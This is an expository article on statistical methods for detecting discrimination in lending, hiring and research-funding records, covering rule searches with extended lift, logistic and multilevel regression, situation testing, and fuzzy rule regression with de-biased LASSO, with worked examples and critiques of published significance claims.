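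The search can also reveal favourable treatment. The table includes five women who were not single, had been in their jobs for less than a year, and had no known property and no guarantor. All five had a good rating, a rate 2.14 times that for everyone in those circumstances. Ruggieri and colleagues suggest this might reflect a policy of helping disadvantaged groups. They also ran the search with single men and people in their forties on the list to look for favouritism.

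The researchers also applied the search to a table that recorded outcomes rather than decisions. It covered 827 bank loans, each labelled by whether the customer had repaid without problems. Among customers who had no credit card, lived in high-crime districts and had loans of 30 to 42 months, half of those over 56 had trouble repaying, about six times the average for that whole group. No one had discriminated against the older customers in this table, but a bank that used this pattern as a rule for refusing loans would discriminate against older people. A model trained on the table could learn the same rule.

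### How large a lift is too large?

Ruggieri and colleagues describe α as the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination, but the analyst has to choose its value. They use 3 in their examples. Hajian (2013), in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, altered training data so that discriminatory rules no longer reached the threshold. Hajian tried values of α from 1.2 to 1.7, partly on the same German table. Of the four rules printed above, the search flags two when α is 3 and all four when α is 1.5.

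A high threshold can also be impossible to reach, because extended lift compares a group with an average that includes the group itself. Ruggieri and colleagues prove that extended lift equals the group's share of the people with the label, divided by its share of everyone in the context. At Bank B, women were half of the older applicants and two-thirds of the older applicants it refused, which again gives 1.33. A group cannot make up more than 100 per cent of the refusals, so if women are half of the applicants in some context, their extended lift for refusals cannot exceed 2, even if the bank refuses every woman and accepts every man. A search with α at 3 would miss this case even with the stronger test, because the lift for approvals is 0 and the larger of the two values is still 2.

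The problem is worst when the protected group is a large majority. Suppose a bank refuses 27 of 90 foreign workers (30 per cent) and 1 of 10 other applicants (10 per cent). Foreign workers are three times as likely to be refused as the others, but the refusal rate for all applicants is 28 per cent, so the extended lift is only 1.07.

*A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012) compared seven ways of measuring the gap. One was the risk ratio, which divides the protected group's refusal rate by that of everyone else in the context, and equals 3 for the foreign workers in the example. In the German credit data, with a minimum support of 2 per cent, the highest risk ratio was 9.5 and the highest extended lift was 1.8. The rule with the highest risk ratio was not among the 1,000 rules with the highest extended lifts. An analyst only has time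 to examine the top of the list by hand, so the choice of measure can determine whether she sees a pattern.

The law does not settle which measure to use. According to the same paper, the EU's Court of Justice has put more emphasis on the ratio of refusal rates, while US courts mainly compare acceptance rates. Of the measures that compare a protected group directly with everyone else, these two differed most in which rules they ranked in the top 1,000. A common US benchmark, the four-fifths rule, treats a group's acceptance rate as suspect if it is below 80 per cent of the comparison group's. It would not flag the used-car customers, although the women's rate of bad ratings was four times the average. Their rate of good ratings was 84.6 per cent, which would be above the limit even if every other customer in that context had a good rating.

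### Legitimate differences between groups

A more basic objection is that a high lift does not show that the people being compared were alike, because the search holds constant only the fields in a rule's context. *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from MPI-SWS, points out that a defendant could challenge such figures in court because they combine decisions about people with very different skills. At the haulage firm mentioned earlier, a rule about women could have a high lift simply because fewer women have a truck-driving licence.

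Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini regard a flagged rule only as prima facie evidence, meaning that it calls for an explanation, and they expect an analyst to examine it. They also proposed a way to test the explanation with further rules. *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (Pedreschi, Turini and Ruggieri, 2010) describes a system they built that represents arguments against an allegation of discrimination alongside the rules that support it.

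The slides illustrate the idea with an employer in New York who turns down 58 per cent of women. The employer replies that the job involves driving a truck. The analyst looks up two more rules and finds that the employer turned down 81 per cent of the applicants who could not drive a truck, and that 91 per cent of the women could not. The explanation has to pass two tests, with a strictness p between 0 and 1:

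1. The refusal rate of people without the qualification must be at least p times the refusal rate of women.
2. At least a share p of the women must lack the qualification.

The employer passes the first test even when p is 1, because 81 per cent is more than 58 per cent. It passes the second when p is no higher than 0.91. The closer p is to 1, the better the requirement explains the refusals, if the law accepts the requirement as a legitimate ground.

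These tests rule out some false alarms, but the three percentages do not show what happened to the 9 per cent of women who could drive a truck, who have the strongest reason to complain. To check this, the search must compare female drivers with male drivers, which it can do only if the table records who can drive and includes enough female drivers to meet the minimum support. Situation testing, a later method by the same researchers, compares each refused person with the most similar people inside and outside the group.

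The slides mention two further limitations. The search produces a long list of local patterns but no overall description of who does and does not suffer discrimination. Dividing income or age into ranges also loses information, since customers aged 52 and 53 may fall into different ranges while those aged 53 and 80 share one.

### Rule searches in 2025 and 2026

A search with a high minimum support can miss a large disparity, as a recent study of mortgage records shows. Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, examined 103,481 applications from the Chicago area in 2023. Lenders had refused 38.6 per cent of Black applicants and 20.9 per cent of white ones. The search produced 2,214 rules, but only three concerned refusals. All three involved high debt relative to income, and none included race, sex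 or ethnicity.

The researchers suggest that racial bias operates indirectly, through financial fields correlated with race. But they acknowledge that their minimum support of 10 per cent was too high. Black applicants were 15.6 per cent of the total, and lenders refused 38.6 per cent of them, so refused Black applicants made up about 6 per cent of all records, and no rule linking Black applicants to refusal could have met the minimum. The search also required a confidence of at least 50 per cent, which would have excluded the simple rule "if Black, then refused" even with a lower minimum support. The lack of rules about race is therefore no evidence about how lenders treated Black applicants.

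Rathod and colleagues did find gaps with another method. They grouped applicants with similar incomes, loan amounts, debts and loan-to-value ratios into five clusters, and compared refusal rates within each. In one cluster, lenders refused 44.8 per cent of Black applicants and 20.3 per cent of white ones. The clusters are broad and the data include no credit scores, so legitimate differences may explain part of this gap.

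Searching each protected group separately makes patterns in small groups easier to find, because large groups cannot crowd them out. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) does this for every protected trait and every combination of traits, such as Black women. In the Chicago data, refused applicants would make up 38.6 per cent of the records in a search limited to Black applicants, well above the 10 per cent minimum. The method also replaces extended lift with the confidence for people in the group minus the confidence for people outside it, which avoids comparing the group with itself. In the paper's example, a rule predicts a low income for 90 per cent of Black people with a master's degree and 40 per cent of others with one, a difference of 50 percentage points.

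Lenders and colleagues apply the search to a trained model's predictions. They keep only rules whose difference is large enough and statistically significant. When a new case matches one of these rules, the system compares it with similar past cases to decide whether the prediction looks unfair. If it does, the system refers the case to a human reviewer when the model was confident, and usually reverses the prediction when it was not. The reviewer also sees the rule, which gives them a reason to question the prediction. In their experiments, this method reduced the differences between groups in error rates and favourable decisions among the cases the system decided itself.

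*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) describes a system that uses a rule search to find subgroups in which two groups have different average outcomes, and then looks for causes of the difference. The system defines subgroups only by traits that people cannot change, which leaves far fewer combinations to search. But a bias confined to one branch or one type of loan would not appear as a separate subgroup, because branch and loan type are not personal traits.

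*Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) combines rules with principal component analysis, a method that summarises many fields by a few weighted sums. Such sums cannot represent interactions, so the study also searches for rules with two conditions. It repeats the search 30 times and records how often each pair of conditions appears and how much its lift varies. In the search for rules with one condition, a field for daytime or evening attendance appeared among the high-lift rules for the majority group in 29 of the 30 runs, but only once for the minority group. A field that appears in many runs is less likely to be an accident of one run, but repeating the search on the same table cannot correct for peculiarities of the table itself.

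## What can regression show, and what does it miss?

Regression can hold twenty fields constant at once, whereas a rule search holds only a few, so regression compares people who are more alike. But the analyst usually estimates one average effect for the whole protected group, which can show that women did worse than comparable men without showing which women did worse.

### One coefficient for the whole group

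When a label has two values, such as "approved" and "refused", analysts usually choose logistic regression. It works with odds, meaning the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. In the first example of 200 loan applications, the bank approved 60 per cent of the men, so a man's odds of approval were 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A woman's were 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Logistic regression sets the natural logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the fields:

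log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × x₂ + b₃ × x₃ + …

Here p is the probability of approval, "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and x₂, x₃ and so on are controls such as savings and income. The computer finds the coefficients b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on that make the recorded decisions most probable. e^b₁ is a woman's odds of approval divided by those of a man with the same values in all the other fields. Without controls, b₁ in the example is −0.81, and e^−0.81 = 0.44, which is the women's odds of 0.67 divided by the men's odds of 1.5. A b₁ of 0 would mean equal odds.

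Readers can easily mistake a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities. In the example, women's odds of getting a loan were 0.44 times men's, but women got loans two-thirds as often. If the bank had approved only 6 per cent of men, the same ratio of odds would mean that it approved 2.8 per cent of women, less than half the rate for men.

Each coefficient has a standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample. The usual test of significance, the Wald test, divides the coefficient by its standard error. A result of about 2 or −2 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

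A regression coefficient for sex measures only the difference between men and women that the controls leave unexplained. Even if the coefficient is highly significant, part of that difference may come from information missing from the data, such as credit scores. Romei and Ruggieri quote advice to treat such an analysis as a measure of how much of a gap the recorded fields explain, not as a measure of discrimination.

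### Effects that differ between subgroups

At Bank B, which disadvantaged only women aged 50 or over, a logistic regression with sex and age as separate inputs gets all four approval rates wrong:

| Applicants | Actual rate | Predicted without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 60% | 70% |
| Women under 50 | 60% | 50% |
| Men 50 or over | 60% | 50% |
| Women 50 or over | 20% | 30% |

The coefficient for women is −0.85, so according to this model women of any age have 0.43 times the odds of men of the same age. In fact the younger women had the same odds as the younger men, and the older women had one-sixth of the older men's odds.

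The analyst can correct this by adding an interaction term, b₃ × woman × older, which is nonzero only for older women. The coefficient b₁ then describes the effect of being a woman among applicants under 50, and b₁ + b₃ describes it among those aged 50 or over. At Bank B, b₁ becomes 0 and b₃ is −1.79. Since e^−1.79 is about one-sixth, the model now reproduces all four rates.

She has to think of the interaction beforehand or include every possible one. For the earlier table with ten fields and three values per field, the separate effects need 20 coefficients besides b₀. All the interactions between two fields need another 180, and those between three fields another 960. With 10,000 records, many of these coefficients would be estimated from too few people to be reliable.

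### Many small subgroups at once

Multilevel models need far fewer coefficients than ordinary regression to cover every combination of traits. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates them with invented blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and four levels each of education, income and age give 384 subgroups, 37 of which have fewer than ten people. An ordinary regression with every interaction needs 384 coefficients, while the multilevel model needs 13 for the separate traits, plus one number for how widely the subgroups vary around what those traits predict.

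The model then estimates each subgroup's average by pulling the recorded average towards the prediction from the separate traits:

estimate = A + R × (M − A), where R = V / (V + W / n)

M is the subgroup's recorded average, A is the average predicted from its separate traits, and n is the number of people in it. V is the variance of the subgroups' true averages around their predicted averages, and W is the variance among people within a subgroup. In the tutorial's data, V is 0.80 and W is 90.27. For a subgroup of ten people, R is 0.08, so if their average is 10 units above the prediction, the estimate is 0.8 units above it. For 100 people, R is 0.47, and for 1,000 it is 0.90.

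For yes-or-no outcomes, the model does the same with the logarithm of the odds. When Evans and colleagues classified the invented people as diabetic or not, women had slightly lower odds of diabetes than men with the same other traits. But the single coefficient for women does not show that the subgroup with the highest estimated rate, 40.5 per cent, was Black women aged 60 or over with low-to-middle incomes who had not finished high school.

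Pulling in the estimates prevents many false alarms about small subgroups, but it also hides real biases. The model uses a single V for all the subgroups. If a bank treats 383 subgroups as their separate traits predict and one subgroup very badly, V will be close to zero, and the model will pull the estimate for the badly treated subgroup most of the way back to what its traits predict. Evans and colleagues warn that if most of the small subgroups belong to one minority, the estimates for that minority will be pulled in especially far. An auditor should therefore look at the recorded rates as well.

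In simulations, the estimates were accurate with as few as ten people per subgroup on average, though only under selected conditions. Researchers also dispute what the models reveal about the disadvantage of combined traits, according to *Understanding unequal ageing*. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) examined a related task, measuring how well an AI system works for different subgroups. It found that a regression across all subgroups was considerably more accurate than a separate calculation for each, especially for small subgroups.

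### Research funding in Italy

Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), in *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, combined regression with a search for subgroups to analyse all 3,790 proposals that young scientists submitted to the Italian research ministry in a 2008 funding call. The call had two programmes with separate budgets, one for scientists up to the age of 33 without a permanent post and the other for those up to 39 who had one. Reviewers gave each proposal four scores, and only proposals with full marks on all four went on to an interview.

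| | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| Women's proposals that passed review | 31 of 923 (3.4%) | 31 of 792 (3.9%) |
| Men's proposals that passed review | 43 of 881 (4.9%) | 100 of 1,194 (8.4%) |
| Ratio of odds without controls | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Coefficient for women with controls | −0.33 | −0.87 |
| Standard error | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Ratio of odds with controls | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The controls included the project leader's age, region, type of institution and number of publications, as well as the project's costs and field of research. Adding them barely changed either odds ratio. In the second programme, the coefficient is 2.9 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.004. In the first, the coefficient is not significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for women's odds runs from about a third of men's odds to one and a half times men's odds, so the result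 does not show that women and men had equal chances.

The controls also include the number of women leading any part of the project, including the project leader if she is a woman. Replacing a male leader with a woman therefore changes two inputs. In the second programme, the coefficient for each additional woman is 0.12, so the combined effect is −0.75 and the odds ratio is 0.47, which is still a large gap.

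The regression does not show why reviewers preferred men's proposals in the second programme. Men had published more (48 per cent had over 20 publications, compared with 37 per cent of women), but the number of publications made almost no difference to the odds. The anonymised table had no better measure of the leader's scientific record, and no measure of the proposal's quality apart from the reviewers' own scores.

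Other funders' records give different results. Romei and colleagues describe a well-known analysis of the Swedish Medical Research Council, which in 1995 awarded fellowships to 16 of 62 men and 4 of 52 women. According to the regression, a woman had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score. A later study of the same council's 2004 applications found a small advantage for women.

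In *We found no gender differences in research funding rates*, Vincent Traag reported on over 70,000 applications to eight funders in several countries. Men and women were equally successful, but Traag points out that this does not rule out bias. If universities hire women only when they are better qualified than the men, women should win more grants, so equal rates could hide a bias among funders. Controlling for quality may not help, because measures such as peer review and scientific impact can be biased too.

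### Comparing each woman with her neighbours

The coefficient of −0.87 is an average for 1,986 proposals, and Romei and colleagues wanted to know whether the disadvantage was worse in some subgroups. To find subgroups where it might be, they used situation testing, which was first used to gather evidence for court cases. Two people with matching qualifications, for example a man and a woman, apply for the same job or try to enter the same nightclub, and investigators see whether both succeed. In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted the method to past records, so that an analyst looks for matching pairs among people who have already applied.

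For every woman's proposal that failed peer review, the researchers found the eight most similar proposals by women and the eight most similar by men. They measured similarity using all recorded fields except the leader's sex and the evaluation results. They then subtracted the men's rejection rate from the women's and flagged the proposal if the gap was at least 0.10.

If all eight women failed, one success among the eight men is enough to flag a proposal, because the gap in failure rates is then 1 − 0.875 = 0.125, which is above the threshold of 0.10. Romei and colleagues chose that threshold to be stricter than the 0.05 found in some laws and court cases. But with eight neighbours of each sex, the gap can only be a multiple of 0.125, so both thresholds flag the same proposals.

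The study flagged 26 per cent of the women's rejected proposals in the first programme and 38 per cent in the second. A simple calculation gives the shares to expect if the outcomes of neighbouring proposals are independent:

| Share of women's rejected proposals flagged | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| In the study | 26% | 38% |
| Expected if sex made no difference | 21% | 28% |
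| Expected if the overall gap applied equally to all proposals | 26% | 40% |

The last row is based on the assumption that, within each programme, all women had the same chance of passing and all men had the same higher chance, whatever their other characteristics. This assumption accounts for nearly all the flags, so the number of flags is no evidence that the disadvantage was concentrated in particular subgroups.

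A later version of situation testing adds a confidence interval to each comparison. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) gives a formula for this interval. Under that formula, if a woman's eight female neighbours all failed, at least three of her eight male neighbours would have to succeed for the gap to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also change which men the woman is compared with. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account. A causal model, a set of assumptions about how sex affects the other fields, predicts that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and 13,852 in her account. The method therefore compares the results of women similar to her with those of men whose salaries and balances are close to the predicted ones. It detects more cases than ordinary situation testing,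 but the cases it detects depend on assumptions that others may reject.

The method can also test combinations of traits. Alvarez and Ruggieri found that testing for sex and race discrimination separately missed cases that appeared when they tested for the combination. Romei and colleagues had earlier made a similar check in the second Italian programme and found that the gap was no larger for women from the historically disadvantaged south than for women in general.

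### From flagged proposals to rules

Next, Romei and colleagues trained models to predict which of the women's rejected proposals had a flag. They used rule lists and decision trees, which classify a record through a series of questions about its fields. The most accurate tree had 2,051 end points for the first programme and 4,645 for the second, although women had only 892 and 761 rejected proposals. Trees that size were too large for a lawyer to check, so the researchers picked four rules from their ten best models, partly for statistical reasons and partly because the rules were easy to interpret or related to known stereotypes.

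A model can find such rules even if passes are random, because similar proposals share many neighbours. One successful man can be among the eight nearest men for a cluster of women, and they may all be flagged because of him. A rule that describes the cluster will then look very accurate.

The four rules describe these subgroups:

- **Life sciences:** projects in the first programme with at least two young researchers costing €244,000 or more, whose leaders had at most 12 publications with an average of 8.4 or more authors.
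- **Chemistry:** projects in physical and analytical chemistry in the second programme that cost at least €1,358,000 and had leaders aged 35 or under.
- **Visiting researchers:** projects in the first programme that budgeted at least €187,000 for young researchers and €70,000 for established researchers from abroad.
- **Young leaders:** projects in the second programme whose leaders were 32 or under and asked for at least €310,000.

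Romei and colleagues then ran a separate regression inside each subgroup. Ordinary logistic regression fails when no woman in a subgroup passes, because the best-fitting coefficient is minus infinity, a problem called separation. The researchers used Firth regression, which adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. With sex as the only input, this is equivalent to adding half a record to each of the four counts of men and women who passed and failed.

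| Subgroup | Men passed | Women passed | Coefficient for women | Standard error | Reported significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 2 of 8 | 0 of 25 | −1.64 | 1.40 | 90% |
| Chemistry | 2 of 9 | 0 of 11 | −1.37 | 1.38 | 95% |
| Visiting researchers | 4 of 16 | 0 of 14 | −0.86 | 1.22 | Not significant |
| Young leaders | 16 of 131 | 1 of 70 | −1.20 | 0.63 | 99% |

The paper also states that no woman passed in any of the four subgroups, but its own count for the young leaders includes one.

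### Checking the four results

The reported significance levels do not match the standard errors. In the life sciences and chemistry, the coefficients are about one standard error from zero, which gives p-values of 0.24 and 0.32 in a Wald test. For the young leaders, the p-value would be 0.06, which is not significant even at the 95 per cent level. The same table marks a coefficient for the type of institution as significant at 95 per cent, although it is less than half a standard error from zero.

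Romei and colleagues do not name their test, but they may have used one that does not depend on standard errors. CRAN's manual for a program that runs this type of regression, *Firth's Bias-Reduced Logistic Regression* (2025), describes confidence intervals based on the penalised likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits after subtracting the penalty. The program can also test a field by comparing this fit with and without it, according to RDocumentation (2025). Applied to the counts of men and women alone, this test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the life sciences and 0.15 for chemistry. A different test could therefore explain the life sciences result, but the chemistry result would also depend on the controls.

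The controls are themselves a problem when there are so few successes. The life-sciences regression has at least 14 coefficients besides the constant, but only two of its 33 proposals passed. No method can reliably separate that many effects using two successes.

Counting the possible outcomes avoids these difficulties but ignores the controls. In the life sciences, eight of the 33 proposals came from men. There are 528 ways to choose two proposals from the 33, and in 28 of them both are from men. If reviewers had passed two proposals at random, the probability of both coming from men would be 28 / 528 = 0.053. If they had passed only one, the probability of it coming from a man would be 8 / 33 = 0.24, so the result depends heavily on a single decision.

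The next table gives the same probability for each of the four subgroups, always for a result at least as favourable to men as the one recorded. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that women in the subgroup had the same disadvantage as in their programme as a whole, using the odds ratios without controls.

| Subgroup | If sex made no difference | If women had the programme's average disadvantage |
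|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 0.053 | 0.09 |
| Chemistry | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Visiting researchers | 0.066 | 0.13 |
| Young leaders | 0.005 | 0.11 |

The chemistry result could easily be chance, although Romei and colleagues report it as significant at 95 per cent. The counts for visiting researchers are less likely to arise by chance, but Romei and colleagues do not report that result as significant. They suggest a possible justification for the visiting-researcher result. The women in this subgroup planned to spend relatively more on established researchers, while the call for proposals emphasised hiring young ones.

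For the life sciences, they suggest that reviewers knew too little about project leaders with few publications and many co-authors, and relied on stereotypes about women instead. This is plausible, but two successful men are too few to support it.

Only the young leaders show a clear gap between men and women, and the figure of 0.005 overstates the evidence for it because the rule came from the same records. Romei and colleagues conclude that the bias against these women was greater than in the second programme as a whole, because their coefficient is further from zero (−1.20 against −0.87). But the difference is only 0.33, about half the standard error of the first coefficient. If young women asking for large grants had only the programme's average disadvantage, one success or none among the 70 would still occur about 11% of the time. An interaction term in the regression for the whole programme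 would have tested directly whether their disadvantage was greater.

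## How can rules be built into a regression?

A regression can include a rule as a column. For Bank B, the interaction term was a column with 1 for every woman aged 50 or over and 0 for everyone else. A computer can write thousands of such columns, and LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, can then discard those that add little. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), Friedman and Popescu did this with rules taken from decision trees. One of their examples is a column for people aged 18 to 33 who rent their home and are either single or living with a partner but not married. Being in this group raises the odds of going to bars and night clubs.

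Rass and Dallinger adapted the idea in 2025 to look for bias in training data. In their rule-oriented regression, the analyst writes the rules before looking at the data, then tests the significance of the rules that LASSO keeps. A record can also partly meet a rule's condition.

### Categories that overlap

The rule searches described earlier divide fields such as age at sharp boundaries, whereas fuzzy categories overlap. Each record has a membership value between 0 and 1 for each category, which measures how well the category fits the record.

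To detect bias by an employer who avoids hiring women who might become pregnant, Rass and Dallinger suggest three overlapping age categories: up to 20, 15 to 45, and 40 or over. An 18-year-old belongs partly to the first two. Rass and Dallinger acknowledge that this division is ethically questionable, but a rule can detect the effects of the employer's thinking only if the categories resemble it.

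By default, their program gives every numerical field the categories "low", "medium" and "high", and the user can choose up to seven. Suppose the employees in a salary table have between 0 and 20 years of experience. Membership of "low" is 1 at 0 years and falls steadily to 0 at 10 years. "Medium" rises from 0 at 0 years to 1 at 10 years and falls back to 0 at 20, while "high" rises from 0 at 10 years to 1 at 20. Three invented employees then have these values:

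| Employee | Years of experience | Low | Medium | High | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 32,000 |
| Ben | 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 44,000 |
| Carla | 16 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 59,000 |

The categories of a field such as sex don't need to overlap, so Anna's membership in "woman" is 1 and Ben's is 0. Salaries also have fuzzy categories. If salaries range from 20,000 to 80,000, membership in "low" is highest at 20,000, in "medium" at 50,000 and in "high" at 80,000.

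Because the categories are equally wide, one extreme value can make them useless. If the table also included a director earning 2 million, nearly everyone else's salary would be classed as low. Dallinger's online guide to the program, *Fuzzy-Regression XAI*, therefore recommends removing outliers first.

### From a rule to a column

For the rule "if the employee is a woman and her experience is low, then her salary is low", the program takes the smaller of Anna's two membership values, 1 and 0.6, as the degree to which she meets the condition. It then multiplies 0.6 by a salary that represents "low salary". The program uses the middle of the range where membership of "low salary" is highest, but this example uses the peak of 20,000 to keep the arithmetic simple. Anna's value for this rule is therefore 0.6 × 20,000 = 12,000.

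With four rules, the three employees have the following values, in thousands:

| Rule | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: if woman, then low salary | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| f₂: if low experience, then low salary | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| f₃: if high experience, then high salary | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| f₄: if woman and low experience, then low salary | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In the matrix used for the regression, each employee has a row and each rule has a column. There is also a column of ones for the constant, so Anna's row is (1, 20, 12, 0, 12). The regression predicts her salary as a weighted sum of these numbers:

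predicted salary = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄

The program looks for coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual salaries. If the coefficients were 44, −0.1, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, Anna's predicted salary would be 44 − 2 − 4.8 + 0 − 2.4 = 34.8, or 34,800. The column f₄ allows low experience to reduce the predicted salary more for women than for men, which neither f₁ nor f₂ could do.

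These columns depend only on sex and experience, not on salary. The words "then low salary" only determine the number by which the program multiplies the membership value.

### Rules written before seeing the data

Testing a rule on the same records that suggested it overstates the evidence, as with the young project leaders in the Italian study. Rass and Dallinger therefore want the analyst to write down the suspected rules first. The analyst can also have the program generate every rule with one or two conditions, but they recommend this mainly when a search based on specific suspicions has failed. The earlier table, with ten fields and three values per field, has 435 possible sets of one or two conditions, which makes 1,305 rules with three possible conclusions for each set. Allowing up to three conditions would raise the total to 11,025 rules, more than the table's 10,000 records.

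Other methods derive the rules from the records. Wang and Mendel proposed one in *Generating fuzzy rules by learning from examples* (1992), and *A Linear-Complexity Rule Base Generation Method for Fuzzy Systems*, by Duţu, Mauris and Bolon, describes it step by step. For each record, the computer picks the best-fitting category in every field and writes one rule. Anna's salary of 32,000 has a membership of 0.6 in "low" and 0.4 in "medium", so her record becomes "if woman and low experience, then low salary". The rule's score is the product of the membership values, 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

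Suppose another woman, Dora, has two years of experience and earns 41,000. Her record becomes "if woman and low experience, then medium salary", with a score of 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. When two rules have the same condition but different conclusions, the method keeps only the one with the higher score, so Dora's rule replaces Anna's. This would happen even if there were 20 women exactly like Anna, because the method compares the scores of single records, not the number of records that support each rule.

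A later version described by Duţu and colleagues averages the salaries of all records that share a condition, weighting each record by how well it fits the condition. For Dora and 20 women like Anna, the average is about 32,600, so the rule's conclusion is "low salary". In one experiment, on data from a smooth mathematical function, averaging reduced the mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.020. Because it averages records, this version can find a pattern that exists only across several of them. But it still takes the rules from the data, so an analyst would need separate data to test them.

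Rass and Dallinger's procedure also depends partly on the data. Before the regression, their program can discard rules with a low priority score, which depends partly on how often the condition and conclusion occur together in the table. Even a rule written in advance may therefore reach the significance test only because it fits the data well. The program also lets analysts give their own rules extra priority by adding them to a list.

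### Thinning the rules with LASSO

With hundreds of overlapping rules, ordinary regression becomes unstable or has no unique solution. LASSO deals with this by adding a penalty to the errors. In the version used by van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2014), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, it minimises

average squared error + 2λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + |β₃| + …)

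The analyst chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. In the simplest case, the columns are unrelated and all have an average square of 1. LASSO then moves each ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 1, coefficients of 3, −1.5 and 0.4 become 2, −0.5 and 0. Rass and Dallinger drop rules whose coefficients end up below 0.00000001.

The penalty can remove the rules an auditor is looking for. Friedman and Popescu point out that it falls more heavily on columns that vary little, such as a column of zeros and ones for a very small subgroup. If the columns are unrelated, a rule that covers 1 per cent of the records needs an effect about 25 times as large as one that covers half of them to stay in the model at the same λ. They accept this because estimates for tiny subgroups are unreliable. An analyst can prevent it by rescaling all columns to vary equally, but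 the model will then also keep more accidental patterns in small subgroups.

When columns overlap perfectly, different sets of coefficients can give the same predictions and the same total penalty. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) proposes a way to list these alternatives instead of reporting only one. Rass and Dallinger cite it to explain why their results depend heavily on λ, since fuzzy categories and automatically generated rules produce many overlapping columns. A rule may therefore be missing from their output only because the regression kept another rule that describes the same people.

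### Testing the rules that remain

The usual significance test is not suitable for LASSO coefficients because the penalty pulls them towards zero. Rass and Dallinger first used LASSO only to select rules and then ran an ordinary regression on the selected rules, but this produced either very few or very many significant rules. They settled on the de-biased LASSO of van de Geer and colleagues, which estimates how much of each effect the penalty removed and adds it back.

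In the simple case above, a coefficient fell from 3 to 2, so a remaining effect of 1 is still present in the errors, and the correction restores the 3. It also restores the 0.4 that LASSO had set to zero. When columns are related, the program has to separate each rule's effect from the others. For rule j, it runs a further LASSO that predicts the rule's column from all the other columns. Let z be the part of the column that this LASSO cannot predict, and e the errors of the salary predictions. The corrected coefficient is

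bⱼ = βⱼ + Σze / Σzfⱼ

where each sum runs over all records. If σ is the typical size of the random variation in salaries, the standard error of bⱼ is approximately

σ√(Σz²) / Σzfⱼ

Dividing bⱼ by this standard error gives a p-value in the same way as in the Wald test.

van de Geer and colleagues proved that this works under certain conditions. One is that only a few columns have real effects, compared with √n / log p for n records and p columns. For 10,000 records and 1,305 columns, this ratio is about 14. The theory gives no exact limit, but Rass and Dallinger's analysis of Boston house prices, in which 433 rules were significant, is hard to reconcile with it.

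Another condition is that no column is a weighted sum of the others. If f₂ were an exact copy of f₁, no data could separate their effects, and z would be zero without the penalty in the further LASSO. Because the penalty leaves a small remainder, the program can still print a p-value, but the proof no longer guarantees that the p-value is correct. Near-copies cause a milder form of this problem. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) compared this type of correction with one that Javanmard and Montanari proposed in 2014. The type that Rass and Dallinger use detected weak effects better in idealised data, while the other worked better with complicated correlations, which are common among fuzzy rules.

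The program's output can also be confusing because it prints the LASSO estimate of the coefficient but the p-value for the corrected estimate, and the two estimates can differ considerably. Harris and Breheny (2025) report in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* that confidence intervals from de-biased methods often do not contain the original LASSO estimate. In Dallinger's sample output, a rule linking management jobs to high salaries has a coefficient of 0.128 and a p-value of 0.54. A rule linking low experience to very low salaries has a slightly smaller effect, −0.115, but a p-value of 0.018.

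### Tracing a rule back to records

After finding an unwanted rule, the analyst will want to know which records are responsible. She could delete one record at a time and repeat the test, but a joint pattern rarely depends on a single record. If she deleted one woman's refused application from the first example of 200 loan applications, the gap in approval rates would shrink only from 20 percentage points to 19.6. The exception is a very small subgroup, such as the Italian life-science proposals, where one decision made a large difference. Repeating the whole analysis for every record would also take a long time.

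Rass and Dallinger instead calculate how much a rule contributes to the prediction for each record. For rule j and record i, the score is

ρᵢⱼ = |βⱼfⱼ(xᵢ)| / Σₖ|βₖfₖ(xᵢ)|

Here xᵢ stands for the record's field values, and the sum covers all the terms in the prediction. Anna's terms are 44, −2, −4.8, 0 and −2.4, which add up to 53.2 if we ignore the minus signs. The term for the rule "if woman, then low salary" is −2, so the rule's score is 2 / 53.2 = 3.8 per cent. The score is 3.3 per cent for Carla and 0 for Ben. The program lists the ten records with the highest scores for each rule.

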